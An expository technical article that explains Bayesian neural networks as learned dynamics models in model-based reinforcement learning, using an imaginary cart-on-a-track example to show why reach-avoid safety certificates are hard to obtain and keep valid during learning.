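# Bayesian neural networks as learned dynamics models in reinforcement learning, and why their safety is hard to guarantee

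## Learned dynamics models, policies and Bayesian neural networks

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error how to act so as to collect as much reward as possible. In model-based reinforcement learning, the agent also learns a dynamics model, a function that predicts how its surroundings will respond to an action, and it works out most of its behaviour on that model before trying it on the real system. The approach appeals mainly to people who build robots and other machines, because each trial on the real hardware takes time and a bad one can wreck it. One kind of dynamics model, the Bayesian neural network (BNN), also gives a measure of how uncertain each prediction is. This has raised the hope that engineers could prove how likely a machine is to behave safely before it moves.

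A small example is enough to introduce the concepts. A cart runs on a straight track ten metres long, with a buffer at the left end and a cliff at the right. It has to come to rest between the 8-metre and the 9-metre mark, and nobody has measured the friction of the track. (The cart is imaginary, and so are its numbers.)

### States, actions and reward

Once a second, the cart's controller reads the state $x$, the cart's position and speed, and chooses an action $u$, the push of the motor. The policy $\pi$, which some authors call a "strategy" or "controller", assigns an action to each state. The cart then moves to a new state $x'$ with transition probability $p(x' \mid x, u)$. This is a distribution over next states because the rails are uneven, so the same push from the same state does not always take the cart to the same spot. After each step the controller receives a reward $R(x, u)$,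 a single number. The reward might be 1 for every second the cart stands in the goal and $-100$ if it goes over the edge.

*Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a textbook, combines these pieces into a Markov decision process, the standard formal setting of reinforcement learning. The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward,

$$V^{\pi} = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^{t} R(x_t, u_t)\right],$$

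where $T$ is the number of steps and the discount factor $\gamma$, at most 1, lets later rewards count for less.

This objective accounts for safety only through the average reward. In thirty-second runs without discounting, a policy that reaches the goal one second sooner but falls once more in every 200 runs gains 1 in average reward from the speed and loses a little over 0.5 from the falls, so it scores higher. This is a good reason to state safety as a probability separate from the reward.

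### The learning cycle

The controller does not know the transition probabilities. Model-free methods never estimate them and improve the policy directly from the rewards, which takes a lot of experience. Deisenroth, Fox and Rasmussen (2015), in *Gaussian Processes for Data-Efficient Learning in Robotics and Control*, put the need at thousands of trials for many methods, even where the state has few dimensions and the dynamics are fairly benign. Their own method, PILCO, is a clear case of the model-based alternative. Applied to the cart, it would run like this:

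1. The controller sends random pushes to the motor and records every transition: state, action, next state.
2. It fits a dynamics model to all the transitions recorded so far.
3. It improves the policy on the model. It feeds each prediction back into the model to get the next one, adds up the predicted cost (reward with the sign reversed), and adjusts the policy's parameters in whichever direction lowers that cost, until the gains stop.
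4. It runs the improved policy on the real cart, records what happens and goes back to step 2.

A rollout is a trajectory simulated by feeding the model's predictions back into it. Other methods vary step 3. Some have no explicit policy and instead plan a sequence of actions on the model, take the first one and plan again. Dyna-style methods use rollouts as extra training data for a model-free learner. *All Models are Wrong, Knowing Where is Useful* (Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues, 2026) reports that they give the best current results where the state consists of a robot's readings of its own body. In all these methods, most of the experience that shapes the behaviour can come from the model, so its errors matter more than in forecasting. An optimiser also tends to find the errors that make a policy look good, which is known as model exploitation.

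A model fitted in the ordinary way does not indicate when its predictions may contain such errors. Deisenroth and colleagues illustrate this with a handful of observed transitions on a one-dimensional system. Many curves pass through the points but differ elsewhere. A long rollout using just one of these curves will often leave the range of the data, where the predictions are essentially arbitrary but are still single definite numbers. If the cart has only driven on the left half of the track, every prediction about the last metre before the cliff is essentially arbitrary in this way.

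PILCO deals with the problem by using a Gaussian process, a Bayesian model of functions whose one-step predictions have a closed form. Gaussian processes become computationally demanding as datasets and state spaces grow. *Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a survey, gives this as the reason for the interest in Bayesian methods for neural networks.

### From one network to a distribution over networks

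A neural network $f_w(x, u)$ predicts the next state from the current state $x$ and action $u$, and its predictions depend on a long list of numbers, the weights $w$. Ordinary training searches for one good setting of $w$, whereas a Bayesian neural network (BNN) keeps a probability distribution over all settings.

It starts from a prior, $p(w)$, a distribution chosen before any data come in. *A Theoretically Grounded Application of Dropout in Recurrent Neural Networks* (2015) gives a common choice, a standard Gaussian for the weights. Nobody has real expertise about what the weights of a network should be, so the choice owes more to convenience than to knowledge of carts. Next comes the likelihood, $p(\mathcal{D} \mid w)$, which measures how probable the recorded transitions $\mathcal{D}$ would be if $w$ were the right setting. Bayes' rule combines them into the posterior:

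$$p(w \mid \mathcal{D}) = \frac{p(\mathcal{D} \mid w)\, p(w)}{p(\mathcal{D})}.$$

Suppose, for simplicity, that only five settings of the weights are possible, each representing a track with uniform friction. They predict that a cart coasting at 2 metres per second will travel 1.3, 1.4, 1.5, 1.6 or 1.7 metres in the next second. The prior gives each setting a probability of 20%. Uneven rails scatter the actual distance around the prediction with a standard deviation of 5 centimetres. The cart then makes one test run on the left half of the track and travels 1.52 metres. Multiplying each prior by its likelihood and rescaling the results to total 1 gives posterior probabilities of 73% for the 1.5-metre network, 22% for the 1.6-metre network, just over 4% for the 1.4-metre network and about 0.1% for the other two combined.

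To predict, a BNN averages over the posterior. Wicker, Laurenti and colleagues (2023), in *Probabilistic Reach-Avoid for Bayesian Neural Networks*, write the resulting predictive distribution as

$$p(x' \mid x, u, \mathcal{D}) = \int \mathcal{N}\left(x' \mid f_w(x, u), \sigma^2 I\right) p(w \mid \mathcal{D})\, dw.$$

Inside the integral, $\mathcal{N}$ is a Gaussian centred on one network's prediction, with variance $\sigma^2$ for the noise in the system. The identity matrix $I$ means that the noise is independent and has the same variance in each component of the state. The integral averages these Gaussians, weighting each by the posterior probability of its network. In practice, one draws perhaps a few dozen settings of $w$ from the posterior and takes the unweighted average of their Gaussians.

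Averaging over the networks can change a safety estimate by orders of magnitude. Suppose the cart has overshot and is at 8.2 metres, coasting at 2 metres per second. The middle network predicts that it will be at 9.7 metres one second later. The edge lies six standard deviations beyond that, so under this network alone the chance of going over within the second is about one in a billion. Averaged over all five networks with their prior weights, the chance is about 1 in 220, nearly all of it from the network with the slipperiest track. The test run makes that network very unlikely, which lowers the chance to about 1 in 29,000.

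### Epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty

The spread of the predictive distribution has two sources. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of data, and more data can reduce it. Aleatoric uncertainty is randomness in the environment itself, which no amount of data removes. For a BNN with Gaussian noise the variances simply add:

$$\operatorname{Var}(x') = \sigma^2 + \operatorname{Var}_{w}\left(f_w(x, u)\right).$$

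Before the test run, the five predictions for the cart have a standard deviation of 14 centimetres, and variation from the rails has a standard deviation of 5 centimetres. The combined standard deviation is the square root of the sum of their squares, about 15 centimetres. The test run reduces the disagreement between the networks to about 5 centimetres but doesn't change the variation from the rails, so the total falls to about 7 centimetres. A hundred more runs would bring the total close to 5 centimetres but not below it, because they wouldn't reduce the variation from the rails.

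A dynamics model that ignores aleatoric uncertainty can make wrong predictions even with unlimited data. *Model-based Reinforcement Learning* points out that a deterministic network trained to minimise squared error learns the average of the possible next states. If a loose joint in the rail stops the cart at 6 metres half of the time and lets it roll on to 8 the other half, the network predicts 7, where the cart never ends up. The BNN in the equation above can have the same problem, because its noise is a single bell curve with the same width everywhere on the track.

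Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty are harder to separate than the arithmetic implies. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) argues that researchers use each term for several distinct quantities, and that with finite data the usual formulas only estimate the reducible and irreducible parts, sometimes badly. *Position* (2025), a paper on uncertainty in language-model agents, cites experiments in which aleatoric estimates flagged unfamiliar inputs about as well as epistemic estimates, which are supposed to serve that purpose. In the cart example, if some stretches of track are wet and the state does not record wetness, the resulting scatter looks like irreducible noise, yet a moisture sensor would remove most of it. The distinction is still useful because it helps an engineer decide whether to collect more data.

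### Approximating the posterior

The denominator $p(\mathcal{D})$ in Bayes' rule is a sum over every possible setting of the weights. This sum is easy to compute for five networks, but nobody can compute it exactly for a non-linear network with thousands of weights, so in practice BNNs use an approximation.

Hamiltonian Monte Carlo draws samples from the posterior over a network's weights by simulating a ball rolling over a landscape. Each position represents a setting of the weights, and more probable settings lie lower. The method gives the ball random kicks and records its positions as the samples. Wicker and colleagues note that the method assumes no particular shape for the posterior and is correct in the limit of many samples, but it is slow for large networks.

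Variational inference approximates the posterior with a simpler distribution, usually a Gaussian, and adjusts its centre and spread to minimise some measure of divergence from the true posterior. This turns inference into ordinary optimisation, which scales much better, but the approximation is inaccurate wherever the true posterior does not have the assumed shape.

Dropout switches off a random selection of a network's units on each pass, and was originally used to prevent overfitting. If it is left on at prediction time, the network's answer varies from pass to pass, and the spread of the answers is used to estimate epistemic uncertainty. *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025) likens each random pattern of dropped units to a draw from the posterior, but warns that the patterns do not explore the weights well enough to represent it. *Bayesian neural networks via MCMC* (2023),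 a tutorial on sampling methods, rejects dropout as an alternative to sampling.

Probabilistic ensembles are the most common option in reinforcement learning. An ensemble consists of several networks trained separately, from different random starting weights and often on resampled data. Each network predicts both a mean and a variance for the next state. According to Frauenknecht and colleagues, the predicted variances capture aleatoric uncertainty, and disagreement between the networks reflects epistemic uncertainty.

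Researchers disagree about whether an ensemble counts as Bayesian. Frauenknecht and colleagues list ensembles under Bayesian neural networks. Hoffmann and Elster (2021), in *Deep Ensembles from a Bayesian Perspective*, treat them as approximating the posterior with a few isolated points, one per trained network. *Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?* (2025) notes that adding more networks never makes an ensemble converge to the true posterior, though ensembles often beat variational inference in practice. Loaiza-Ganem, Villecroze and Wang (2025), in *Deep Ensembles Secretly Perform Empirical Bayes*, prove that under idealised conditions an ensemble does perform exact Bayesian averaging, but for a prior that is learned from the data and puts all its probability on the parameter settings that fit those data best. Such a prior is very different from one fixed beforehand. In the strict sense an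 ensemble is not a BNN, and a proof about one does not automatically apply to the other.

### The reach-avoid probability

With a predictive distribution in hand one can ask for the probability that a policy does its job safely. Let $G$ be the goal region, $S$ a set of safe states outside the goal, and $N$ the number of steps allowed. States in neither set are unsafe. Wicker and colleagues define the reach-avoid probability of a policy $\pi$ from a starting state $x_0$ as

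$$P_{\text{reach}} = \Pr\left[\exists k \in [0, N]:\; x_k \in G \text{ and } x_{k'} \in S \text{ for all } k' < k \;\middle|\; x_0, \pi\right].$$

This is the probability that the cart reaches the goal by step $N$ and is in a safe state at every step before it does. The definition sets no condition on what happens afterwards. If $G$ were just the stretch between 8 and 9 metres, a cart that was on that stretch at one reading and over the cliff at the next would count as a success. The goal should therefore include a speed limit, say below 0.1 metres per second. A cart that crosses the stretch too fast is then in a safe state but not in the goal, so it still has to avoid the cliff to count as a success.

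To define $\Pr$, Wicker and colleagues use the BNN's predictive distribution as the transition probability for each step. Their definition samples new weights at every step, as though the track's friction changed each second.

### Safe in simulation, under the model, and in the world

Suppose an engineer reports that the cart's policy is 99% safe. She may mean that she simulated 1,000 rollouts on the learned model and 990 of them reached the goal without a fall. That estimate has sampling error and covers only the starting states she tried. Even if all 1,000 rollouts had finished without a fall, she could rule out only fall rates above 0.3% at 95% confidence.

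She may instead have a proof that $P_{\text{reach}}$ is at least 0.99 under the model. A proved lower bound like this is called a certificate. It accounts for every trajectory the model can generate, including rare ones that no simulation produced, and it can hold for a whole region of starting states, but it still applies only to the model. Wicker and colleagues note that their own results hold only for one specific BNN posterior, so a different approximation method applied to the same data would yield a different number.

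The cart's owner wants to know whether the real cart on the real track will arrive safely in 99 runs out of 100. In the earlier example of the overshooting cart at 8.2 metres, the five networks put the chance of going over within the second at 1 in 29,000. If the last two metres of track are wet, so that the cart covers 1.8 metres in that second on average, it ends up on average exactly at the edge, and the true chance of going over is one half. The calculation that gave 1 in 29,000 is correct, but all five networks assume equal friction everywhere, and the only test run took place on the dry half. A full BNN could let friction vary along the track, and its predictions ought to spread out where it has no data, but whether they spread far enough depends on the prior and the quality of the approximation. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* makes the general point that an action's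 being optimal given one's beliefs implies nothing about how well those beliefs match reality.

Trials on the real system could show whether the policy is safe, without using a model. To support a success rate of at least 99% from one fixed starting state, at 95% confidence, the cart would have to succeed in 299 consecutive runs, and the count would restart after every change to the policy.

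## Why learning the model and the policy together makes safety hard to certify

An engineer who can't do 299 test runs after every change to the policy has to rely on the model instead. But in model-based reinforcement learning, the policy determines which data the model learns from, and the model's errors influence which policy the optimiser selects. Both keep changing while learning continues, so a proof about one version of them soon stops applying to the current version.

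### The policy decides where the data come from

System identification, the practice of fitting models to machines, is older than reinforcement learning. Engineers design test movements that cover the whole range of states and actions, fit the model, and only then use it for a task. Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020), in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, contrast this with model-based reinforcement learning, where the data come from the current policy and are concentrated along the route to the goal.

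After twenty learning cycles, the cart might have thousands of recorded transitions, nearly all from runs in which it began to brake at 5 metres. The optimiser then produces a policy that brakes at 6 metres to save a second. Under this policy the cart passes the 8-metre mark faster than in any recorded run, so the model has to extrapolate where a mistake would send the cart over the cliff. The model's average error on the recorded data doesn't measure its accuracy at these higher speeds, because the data contain no such fast arrivals.

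Lambert and colleagues measured this effect on cartpole, a standard simulated task in which a moving cart balances a pole. They trained 50 networks on data from a working policy and tested them on a grid of points covering all states and actions. The error on the grid grew rapidly as training went on. *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025), a thesis, calls such overfitting tolerable for a single fixed task but a problem once the environment changes, as when rain falls on the track. Emergencies raise the same problem even in a constant environment, since they too take the machine off its usual route.

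Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *When to Trust Your Model*, put a price on the shift. Let $V^{\pi}$ be the expected total reward of a new policy on the real system and $\hat{V}^{\pi}$ the figure that the model predicts. They prove that

$$V^{\pi} \;\ge\; \hat{V}^{\pi} - \left[\frac{2\gamma r_{\max}(\epsilon_m + 2\epsilon_\pi)}{(1-\gamma)^2} + \frac{4 r_{\max}\epsilon_\pi}{1-\gamma}\right].$$

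Here $r_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward per step. The model error $\epsilon_m$ is the average gap between predicted and true next-step probabilities in the states the old policy visited. The policy shift $\epsilon_\pi$ is the largest gap between the action probabilities of the old and new policies in any state. The first term weights policy shift twice as heavily as model error.

The bound is valid but far too loose to use. With rewards between 0 and 1, a discount factor of 0.99, and a model error and policy shift of 1% each, the bracket comes to 598, but no policy can earn a total reward above 100. The inequality therefore guarantees only that the true total is at most 598 below the prediction, which is already certain because both lie between 0 and 100. Janner and colleagues call their analysis overly pessimistic because it assumes nothing about how well the model generalises to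 states outside its training data.

### Optimisation selects favourable errors

If a model's errors make some policies look safer than they are and others look more dangerous, a policy chosen at random is as likely to benefit from the errors as to suffer from them. But an optimiser picks the policy with the best predicted outcome, and that prediction may be the best because of an error in the policy's favour. Eysenbach, Khazatsky and colleagues (2021), in *Mismatched No More*, note that even an accurate model has this problem, since an agent may seek out the small fraction of states where the model is wrong.

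Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, analysed the same effect in business decisions. If a manager always picks the option with the highest estimated value, she should expect disappointment on average, even when every single estimate is unbiased. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer’s Curse*, sets out the short proof. Let $v_i$ be the true value of option $i$ and $\hat{v}_i$ its estimate. Let $i^*$ be the option that looks best and $j$ the one that is best. Then

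$$\hat{v}_{i^*} - v_{i^*} \;\ge\; \hat{v}_{j} - v_{j},$$

because $i^*$ has at least as high an estimate as $j$ and at most as high a true value. The right-hand side averages zero, so the left-hand side averages zero or more.

The cart's safety margin is the distance between the edge and the furthest point the cart reaches. Suppose 100 policies all have a true margin of 1 metre, and a model predicts each margin with an independent Gaussian error of standard deviation $s = 20$ centimetres. The largest of the 100 errors will on average be about 2.5 standard deviations, according to a formula fitted to the Gaussian case in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* (Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues, 2024). The policy that looks best will therefore have a predicted margin of about 1.5 metres, half a metre too much.

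A safety threshold offers little protection against this. If the engineer demands a predicted margin of at least 1.3 metres, each policy taken alone has a 7% chance of passing by luck. The chance that at least one of the 100 passes is 99.9%, and the optimiser will select one that does. Searching more policies makes the problem worse, but only slowly. With 10,000 policies, the best one looks 3.9 standard deviations better than it is.

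Real policies differ in quality and share many of their errors, and both facts weaken the effect. When three options have true values one standard deviation apart, the expected disappointment falls from 0.85 standard deviations to 0.54. (The original paper gave 0.22 because of a simulation error, corrected in Smith and Winkler (2007), *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*.) Errors are shared when, for example, the model overstates the friction everywhere. All 100 margins are then too large by a similar amount, so no policy is selected because of a lucky error. Selection adds no bias in this case, but all the margins are still overestimated.

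### What an exact posterior would fix

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to rank the options by their posterior means instead of their raw estimates. Let $m_i = \mathbb{E}[v_i \mid \mathcal{D}]$ be the expected true margin of policy $i$ given the data. The optimiser's choice depends only on the data, so once the data are fixed, so is the choice, and

$$\mathbb{E}[v_{i^*} \mid \mathcal{D}] = m_{i^*}.$$

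The selected policy's expected margin equals the stated margin, no matter how many policies were compared. The same holds for a probability of safe arrival, provided it is averaged over the posterior with one setting of the weights held fixed throughout each run.

The argument needs a correct prior, meaning one that matches how such tracks and policies really vary. In the example the 100 margins do not vary at all. A prior that reflected this would assign 1 metre to every policy, whatever the model predicted, and there would be no lucky winner. Suppose instead that the engineer correctly expects an average margin of 1 metre but believes the true margins vary with standard deviation $\tau$. Bayes' rule then gives

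$$m_i = 1 + \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + s^2}\,(\hat{v}_i - 1).$$

If she takes $\tau$ to be 20 centimetres, the formula halves each policy's distance from the average, and the winner still looks 25 centimetres safer than it is. Ben-Haim objects to the Bayesian remedy because someone has to supply these distributions. This is especially difficult for a neural network, whose prior is based more on convenience than on knowledge.

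Approximating the posterior reintroduces the bias even when the prior is right. An approximate posterior gives $m_i + e_i$, where $e_i$ is the approximation error for policy $i$. The optimiser tends to select policies with a large $e_i$, just as it tended to select lucky estimates earlier. If the exact means are equal and the approximation errors are independent with a standard deviation of 5 centimetres, the best of 100 policies looks about 12 centimetres too safe. The errors of variational inference or a small ensemble need not be independent or average out to zero, so the real bias could be smaller or much larger.

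This problem also affects certificates. The proof remains valid however many policies are searched, because it establishes what the model implies for each policy separately. But the policy with the highest certified safety tends to be one for which the model is too optimistic, which makes its certificate less reliable for the real system.

### Accurate predictions and good control

Training the model until its predictions are very good may not shrink all these errors, because the usual training objective rewards accurate one-step predictions on the recorded data, while the engineer cares about how the policy performs. Lambert and colleagues named this gap objective mismatch and tested how much it matters.

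They first trained 1,000 models of cartpole and 2,400 of half cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner. For each model they recorded the log-likelihood, a standard score for probabilistic predictions, and the average reward over ten trials of a planner that used it. On data from expert runs, models with better scores tended to earn more reward. When the test data covered the whole range of states and actions, there was no clear trend. They also tracked cartpole networks during training and found that reward peaked at a very different point from where prediction error was lowest, so stopping when the error is lowest can miss the best controller.

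A third experiment deliberately degraded a cartpole model. With the original model, the planner earned a reward of 176, close to the 179 or more of expert runs. A search algorithm then adjusted only the last layer of the network, about 1% of its weights, to lower the reward without worsening the log-likelihood. The reward fell to 98 over five trials, while the log-likelihood improved slightly. Ordinary training does not search for bad models in this way, so the result is little evidence of how often they arise, but it shows that a good validation score cannot rule them out.

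The survey *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) cites work in which further gains in model accuracy improved the policy less and less. It also notes that in Bayesian reinforcement learning, training on one-step transitions is theoretically optimal, because they supply all the information needed to learn the model and choose the policy. On that view, the mismatch comes from imperfect models, as the selection bias does, and would vanish with an exact posterior.

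Some researchers have changed the training objective instead. Lambert and colleagues gave more weight to transitions near the best trajectory. This helped with small datasets, but it requires knowing that trajectory in advance. Models trained on data too close to the trajectory made the planner perform worse, because small disturbances pushed the cart in their experiment into states the models had not learned. Eysenbach and colleagues train the model and policy on a single objective, so that an update to either raises a lower bound on the expected reward. Their practical algorithm, only loosely based on that bound, was competitive with earlier methods and better on some hard exploration tasks.

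### Short rollouts and trusted regions

Janner and colleagues instead used the model less. Their algorithm, model-based policy optimization (MBPO), starts each rollout from a state the agent has visited, follows the model for only a few steps, and trains a model-free learner on these short rollouts. Their initial theory did not support this, because the bound for such rollouts, taken literally, is best at a length of zero, which means not using the model at all.

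They therefore measured how fast the model's error grows as the policy moves away from the one that collected the data. The error grew more slowly when the model had more training data. When they put a measured growth rate of this kind into the bound, the best rollout length could be above zero, provided the model was accurate enough.

In 2019, MBPO needed 300,000 steps on Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, to reach the performance that soft actor-critic, a leading model-free method, reached after 3 million. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, rollouts that grew from 1 to 15 steps during training worked best, and single-step rollouts kept much of the benefit. Rollouts of 200 steps did worse, and at 500 steps the model was too inaccurate for effective learning.

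Janner and colleagues also looked for model exploitation and did not find it. On Hopper, rewards under the model and in the real simulator were highly correlated, and across all the tasks the model tended to underestimate the real reward. This is evidence that selection bias need not dominate in practice, but it concerns average reward, which can hide rare failures. Short rollouts are also not enough to certify safety. Predicting whether the cart will stay on the track for thirty seconds takes thirty predictions in a row, and errors can grow along the way.

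More recent work limits where the rollouts go instead of how long they last. *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (2024) proves a bound for rollouts that stay inside a chosen region. If a policy change improves their predicted reward by more than a constant $C$, it also improves their reward under the real dynamics. The constant depends on the model's worst error inside the region. Computing that error requires knowing the real dynamics, so it has to be estimated instead.

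Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) build on this bound, using epistemic uncertainty as the estimate. Their method cuts off a rollout when the predictions of an ensemble's networks differ by more than a set threshold, or when the uncertainty accumulated along the rollout exceeds a second threshold. They tested it on the Mini Wheelbot, an unstable one-wheeled robot, and report that after 11 minutes of data from the real machine, the learned policy raced it substantially better than a conventional controller that plans ahead with a model.

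That is an impressive result on hardware, but the safety of the approach depends on the uncertainty estimate. Frauenknecht and colleagues assume that the ensemble is flexible enough for disagreement to indicate error. Where all its networks agree but are wrong, the rollout continues, and the optimiser can exploit the model's error as before. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) conclude in their survey *Towards Safe World Models* that the safety of learned dynamics models cannot be inferred from predictive accuracy alone.

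### Certificates expire

A certificate like those Wicker and colleagues compute applies to one policy and one posterior. If either changes, the proof still holds for the old pair but does not cover the new one.

In the five-network example, the posterior after one test run gave a 1 in 29,000 chance that the cart, overshooting at 8.2 metres, would go over the edge within a second. The engineer could therefore certify that the chance was below 1 in 20,000. Suppose the cart makes a second test run and travels 1.66 metres instead of 1.52. This shifts most of the probability to the 1.6-metre network and makes the slipperiest track more plausible, which raises the chance to about 1 in 4,800. That one measurement invalidates the certificate, although neither the cart nor its policy has changed.

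The policy and the model change constantly during learning. MBPO, for example, updates the policy 20 to 40 times for each step on the real system and regularly refits the model. An engineer can avoid most of this problem by stopping the learning, certifying the final policy against the final posterior, and freezing both. But the certificate doesn't cover the trials that produced the data, and she still has to decide what to do when the cart's behaviour in service contradicts the frozen model.

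One can also certify many policies at once. *Provably Safe Model Updates* (Elmecker-Plakolm and Fasterling, 2025) computes a connected region of network weights in which every setting provably meets a specification. Any training method can then update the network, as long as each update ends with a projection back into the region. *SafeAdapt* (2026) applies this idea to reinforcement learning. It uses a dataset of safe demonstrations to build the region around a policy that is safe on an original task. As the policy learns a new task, *SafeAdapt* clips each weight back into the certified range after every update.

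This keeps a guarantee valid when the policy changes, but rules out any better policy outside the region. The guarantee does not cover changes to the dynamics. *SafeAdapt* guarantees safety in the original task, but if new data show that the track is more slippery than expected, that task differs from the one the engineer believed she had certified.

### Gathering the data safely

All of this requires data, and collecting data can be dangerous. To certify that the cart can brake on the last two metres of track, the engineer needs a model that is accurate there. The direct way to get one is to drive the cart there, but she can't certify that drive until she has the model. The first runs are usually random pushes, chosen before any model exists.

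Small risks also add up during training. If each of 100 data-collecting runs has a 1% chance of ending in a fall, the chance of at least one fall is 63%. Frauenknecht and colleagues point out that the scalable methods for controlling such failures only keep them below a set limit on average, which is not enough in many applications.

Many practitioners would reply that the learning cycle repairs most of these problems. *Neural Network Dynamics for Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning with Model-Free Fine-Tuning* (Nagabandi, Kahn and colleagues, 2017) explains that retraining on data from the controller's own runs reduces the mismatch between the training data and the states the controller visits. If a policy exploits a model error, the real run exposes the error and retraining corrects it. Janner and colleagues' measurements support this reply, since more data also made their models more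 accurate for nearby policies.

This reply is largely right about reward, since a disappointing run does little harm and its data improve the next policy. For safety, it works only where errors show up before they cause harm. If the cart slides 10 centimetres too far at the 7-metre mark, refitting can correct the model for the wet rails in time. But a loose joint just before the edge causes no earlier error, so the model would be corrected only after the cart had fallen.

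Rare failures also go uncorrected when the runs used to refit the model don't include them. A policy that sends the cart over the edge once in 1,000 runs has about a 90% chance of completing 100 runs without a fall, and refitting on those runs gives the model no example of the failure.

Broad coverage would help but is seldom practical. For the cart, a grid with ten values each for position, speed and push has 1,000 points. The most complex task that Nagabandi and colleagues tackled has 49 dimensions, so a grid with ten values per dimension would have $10^{49}$ points. Even for the cart, full coverage would require driving at top speed half a metre from the cliff. To learn about that stretch without going there, the engineer has to assume something about it, for instance that friction changes by no more than a known amount per metre. Algorithms for safe exploration depend on such assumptions,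 and data from the dry half of the track cannot confirm them for the wet half.

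## The view that heeding model uncertainty is the practical route to safety

Many engineers who build learning controllers don't expect to prove them safe, but try to make them cautious by having the planner account for the model's uncertainty. If the planner simulates a fast approach to the cliff under twenty plausible models of the track, a few of the simulated carts go over the edge, which raises the predicted penalty for that approach. A slow approach that stays within the range of the data ends near the goal under all twenty models, so the planner chooses it. Nobody has to mark the last two metres of track as unknown, because the models' predictions already differ there. The planner needs only samples from the model, so this method also works with large networks and camera images, where proofs are rarely feasible.

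### Averaging over plausible dynamics

PILCO applies this idea with a Gaussian process. For each step $t$ of a rollout it predicts a Gaussian distribution over the state, with mean $\mu_t$ and variance $\Sigma_t$. Because the current state is already uncertain, the distribution of the next one has no simple form. PILCO computes its exact mean and variance and continues with a Gaussian that has the same two values, a technique called moment matching. The expected cost of the step, $\mathcal{E}_t$, then depends on the policy's parameters $\theta$ in two ways:

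$$\frac{d\mathcal{E}_t}{d\theta} = \frac{\partial \mathcal{E}_t}{\partial \mu_t}\frac{d\mu_t}{d\theta} + \frac{\partial \mathcal{E}_t}{\partial \Sigma_t}\frac{d\Sigma_t}{d\theta}.$$

The first term depends on the cart's predicted position and the second on how uncertain that prediction is. Because of the second term, the optimiser can lower the predicted cost by keeping the cart where the model is more certain.

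Deisenroth and colleagues tested PILCO on a simulated cart that has to swing a hanging pole upright and balance it. After 15 to 20 seconds of data, it succeeded in about 95% of test runs. They reported that every other reinforcement learning method of the time needed at least ten times as much data. A version of PILCO that needs less computation, because it replaces the model with a linear approximation around the predicted mean, succeeded in about 83% of runs. They attribute the difference largely to underestimated variances, which left the optimiser stuck in poor solutions. This is good evidence that overconfident predictions make learning less reliable, but weaker evidence about safety, because success was judged only by whether the pole was balanced.

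PILCO also does not always avoid what the model is unsure about. Its default cost is

$$c(x) = 1 - \exp\left(-\frac{\Delta^2}{2\sigma_c^2}\right),$$

where $\Delta$ is the distance from the target and $\sigma_c$ sets how quickly the cost rises. The cost levels off at 1, so beyond a certain distance it makes almost no difference how far away the cart is. Take the cart on the ten-metre track, with a target of 8.5 metres and a $\sigma_c$ of half a metre. A plan that should bring it to 7 metres, with a standard deviation of 10 centimetres, has an expected cost of 0.99. A plan with the same mean but a standard deviation of 1.5 metres has an expected cost of 0.80, because part of its distribution lies near the target. The optimiser therefore prefers the second plan, although it has a 2.3% chance of sending the cart over the cliff.

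Deisenroth and colleagues present this as an advantage, because it makes the policy explore early in learning and the preference reverses once the predictions are close to the target. An engineer could discourage the risky plan with a large penalty for falling, but the caution would then come from the penalty. Averaging over models would only ensure that the planner counts the predicted falls.

Gaussian processes become slow as data accumulate, so Gal, McAllister and Rasmussen (2016) developed Deep PILCO, which replaces PILCO's Gaussian process with a BNN approximated by dropout. Chua, Calandra and colleagues (2018) report in *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models* that Deep PILCO learned the cart-pole task in 2,000 time steps. PILCO needed only 15 to 20 seconds, or 150 to 200 steps, though the two experiments may have used different settings.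 The network's advantage is that its prediction time does not grow with the amount of data it has learned from.

### Noise with more than one outcome

A BNN whose noise is a single bell curve cannot represent the loose joint that stops the cart at 6 metres half of the time and lets it roll on to 8 the other half. Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues (2016), in *Learning and Policy Search in Stochastic Dynamical Systems with Bayesian Neural Networks*, gave the network an additional random input $z$:

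$$x' = f_w(x, u, z) + \epsilon, \qquad z \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \gamma).$$

Here $\gamma$ is the variance of $z$, and $\epsilon$ is the usual Gaussian noise. The network can learn to predict that the cart stops at 6 metres when $z$ is negative and rolls to 8 metres when $z$ is positive. In general, $z$ stands for unmeasured influences, such as gusts of wind on a boat.

The exact posterior $p$ is out of reach, so they look for a Gaussian approximation $q$ with a small $\alpha$-divergence from it:

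$$D_\alpha[p \,\|\, q] = \frac{1}{\alpha(\alpha - 1)}\left(1 - \int p^{\alpha} q^{1-\alpha}\right).$$

The integral runs over the weights and the random inputs. As $\alpha$ approaches 0, this becomes standard variational inference, which tends to fit one peak of the posterior and miss the others. Values of 1 or more tend to stretch $q$ over the whole posterior. Depeweg and colleagues chose 0.5 as a compromise. (In practice they minimise a sum of local divergences, one for each data point, because the full one is too hard to compute.)

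Their policy search starts from a fixed batch of data recorded on a running system, as is common in industry, where experiments could damage the plant. It draws networks from $q$, simulates the policy under each with fresh random inputs at every step, and adjusts the policy to lower the average cost across these simulations.

The experiments compared several dynamics models on three tasks. In Wet-Chicken, a canoeist earns more reward the closer he paddles to a waterfall, but if he goes over it, he starts again upstream. The second task uses data from a gas turbine. The third is the Siemens Industrial Benchmark, a simulator with 27 hidden variables and 5 observed ones. The average rewards were as follows (higher is better):

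| Dynamics model | Wet-Chicken | Gas turbine | Industrial Benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | −2.71 | −0.65 | −183.5 |
| Gaussian process | −3.05 | −0.64 | −285.2 |
| BNN, variational inference | −2.67 | −0.45 | −180.2 |
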